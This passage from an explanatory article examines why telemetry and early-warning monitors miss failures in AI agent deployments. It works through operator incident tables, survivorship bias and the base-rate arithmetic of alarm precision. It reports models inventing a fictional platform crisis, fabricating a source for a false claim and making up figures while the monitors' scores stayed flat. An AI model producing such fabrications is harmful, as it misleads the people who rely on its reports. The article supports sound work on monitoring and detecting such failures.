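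Some of the incidents might have shown up in the right counts. The last column below is an inference, because Wu reports neither retry rates nor latency.

| What happened | Time unnoticed | What might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The user received no replies | 13 hours | Number of messages delivered |
| A filter stopped working because a program couldn't find a file | 5 days | Count of a warning in the log |
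| A monitoring script crashed | 7 days | Absence of its regular signal |
| Backups to an external drive failed | 60 days | Count of permission errors |

The retry rate of model or tool calls probably would not have changed in any of these cases. In the first, each step worked normally, but the agent had written a note into a file that happened to control its replies. It then answered every message with a short code, which the messaging software removed before delivery.

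Wu, who owns and operates the system, classified the incidents with Claude's help, and nobody checked the classification independently. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive operator may have raised the share of incidents found by reading. The 22 cases are good evidence that failures can last for weeks while checks pass, but the percentages may not apply to other systems. The cases also exclude any failure that nobody had noticed yet.

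### Errors turned into plausible text

In four of the incidents, the system turned an internal error or misleading context into a believable false statement. Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible". One case developed as follows:

1. A malformed character in some collected text caused a program to send an incomplete request.
2. The server rejected the request with an error message.
3. A logging function wrote the message to the place where the next program expected its data.
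4. A language model, asked to find themes in the data, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened.
5. The system sent the analysis to its owner as an ordinary digest.

In the fourth step, the model call succeeds on the first attempt and takes about as long as usual. The context is also about its normal length, because error messages have replaced the missing data. Retries, latency and context length therefore give no warning when the false text appears. The rejected request in the second step was a real error, and counting such errors could have revealed the problem there. Wu fixed the immediate cause by sending log messages to a separate channel.

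Another incident raised no error. The model received a list of relevant research papers as background, concluded that the user's own project had been released to the public, and invented a source for the claim.

Dubey's measurements support the idea that telemetry misses such cases. In one run where the agent made up a figure, the monitor's score stayed flat. In a set of runs without artificial faults, the monitor caught one of three invented counts, and it raised false alarms in 36% of the healthy runs even with a baseline from similar runs. Recalculating the totals caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey deliberately provoked. Some fabrications do come with a warning, though. In the small test by Woo and colleagues, they sometimes followed repeated requests that the service had refused.

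### Failures without precursors

Early warning assumes that a system changes before it fails. One theory of why it should, used widely in ecology and climate science, is critical slowing down. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If a share φ of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, the variance of the signal is

σ² / (1 − φ²),

where σ² is the variance of new disturbances. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and successive measurements become more alike. A model server close to its capacity might show this pattern, since its queue takes longer to clear after each burst of requests.

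Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals. Mathematically, this happens because slow recovery affects a particular combination of variables, which the disturbances or measurements may barely involve. Similarly, an operator who measures latency may miss slow deterioration in an agent's stored memory. False alarms also occur. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify whole classes of systems that always show the signals but never reach a tipping point.

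Chance can also cause a collapse in a system that isn't deteriorating. For example, a burst of traffic can push a vulnerable service into a metastable failure, and no trend in retries or latency will predict when this happens.

Many agent failures are too short for an early warning. In the outside dataset that Dubey used, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the point where they went wrong, and only 7% continued for nine steps or more. Dubey's monitor detected about half of the longer failures and none of the shortest. In a separate set of 30 runs without artificial faults, seven stopped without giving an answer. The monitor couldn't predict these failures, but a five-line program that checked for a missing answer caught all seven.

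Other failures develop slowly but affect only signals that nobody measures, or stay below the detection threshold. Failures can also make the measured signals look better, as when Anthropic reduced Claude Code's reasoning effort and responses became faster.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor can have a high detection rate and still be wrong most of the time when real degradations are rare. Suppose a deployment has a real degradation in 2% of weeks. The monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of healthy weeks. In 1,000 weeks, this gives:

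| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real degradation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Healthy | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, are right. Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*:

share of alarms that are right = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

Improving the detection rate helps little. Even if the monitor caught every degradation, only 29% of its alarms would be right with false alarms in 5% of healthy weeks. At a detection rate of 80%, reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of healthy weeks raises the share of correct alarms to 62%, and a false-alarm rate of 1.6% or less is enough for at least half the alarms to be right. Lower false-alarm rates normally mean missing more degradations, and *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting this trade-off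 before relying on any signal.

Early warning looks more accurate on benchmarks because failures are common there. PrefixGuard examined 359 customer service runs, of which 94 (26%) failed. A monitor that detected 75% of those failures and raised false alarms in 10% of the successful runs would be right in about 73% of its alarms. If only 2% of real sessions fail, that share would drop to 13%. At that rate, the share of correct alarms from Li and colleagues' warning rules would fall from 67% to about 6%.

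Requiring a second signal to confirm the alarm can help a great deal, but only if the two signals' errors are independent. Suppose both signals have the error rates from the table. With independent errors, 84% of joint alarms are correct, although the operator catches only 64% of degradations. If the second signal also gives a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, because a busy Monday affects both, only about 34% of joint alarms are correct.

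Alarms may still be worth having when only a quarter of them are correct. If each takes half an hour to check, checking all 65 takes about 33 hours and finds 16 degradations. That is about two hours per degradation, which is reasonable for a review queue.

The base rate is the hardest number to find. The 2% above is hypothetical, and an operator may need years of records to estimate the real figure for one deployment. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, recommends treating a warning as evidence whose value depends on how common collapse is and what else could have caused the signal. A monitor is also hard to test when failures are rare. Dubey's planned study of invented figures needed at least ten cases, but only two appeared in 55 runs, so the paper makes no claim about how well the monitor detects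 them.

### Studying only histories that ended in failure

After an outage, engineers look for warning signs in the weeks before it. Suppose they review ten outages and find that the retry rate had risen before eight of them. To work out how often a rise is followed by an outage, they also need to count the rises that had no outage after them. If the retry rate also rises in 30% of the weeks that aren't followed by an outage, and 2% of all weeks are followed by one, only about 5% of rises precede an outage.

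*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this mistake with a California criminal case. An expert calculated that fewer than one person in 12 million would match a witness's description, and the court treated this as proof of guilt. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match it too. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 1968.

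They also show that looking only at systems that failed can produce warning signs where no deterioration exists. They simulated an animal population that normally stays near a stable level but dies out if it falls below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so any collapse happened by chance. In 266 runs that collapsed, they measured the variance and the similarity of successive values before the collapse. (The preprint gives the total as both 1,000 and 20,000 runs.) These runs were more likely to show a rise in both measures than runs in general.

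This happens because a population can reach the threshold by chance only through an unusual series of losses close together. Such a series increases the variance and makes neighboring values more alike, as a real approach to a tipping point does. A method that fitted a specific model of deterioration found none in the 266 runs, but Boettiger and Hastings warn that this doesn't make such methods immune to the problem. At the moment of the warning, most populations in the same state would have recovered, so the signals don't count as successful predictions even though every one of these populations collapsed. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any unusually large deviation, whether or not a collapse follows.

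The same problem affects attempts to find overlooked signals in the Claude and Codex cases, because the companies published reports only about periods that had already drawn complaints. An operator can avoid it by running a proposed monitor over the complete history, including the uneventful weeks, and counting every alarm. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments as a stronger test. For agents, this could mean introducing small faults into randomly chosen test deployments and having someone judge the alarms without knowing which deployments have faults.
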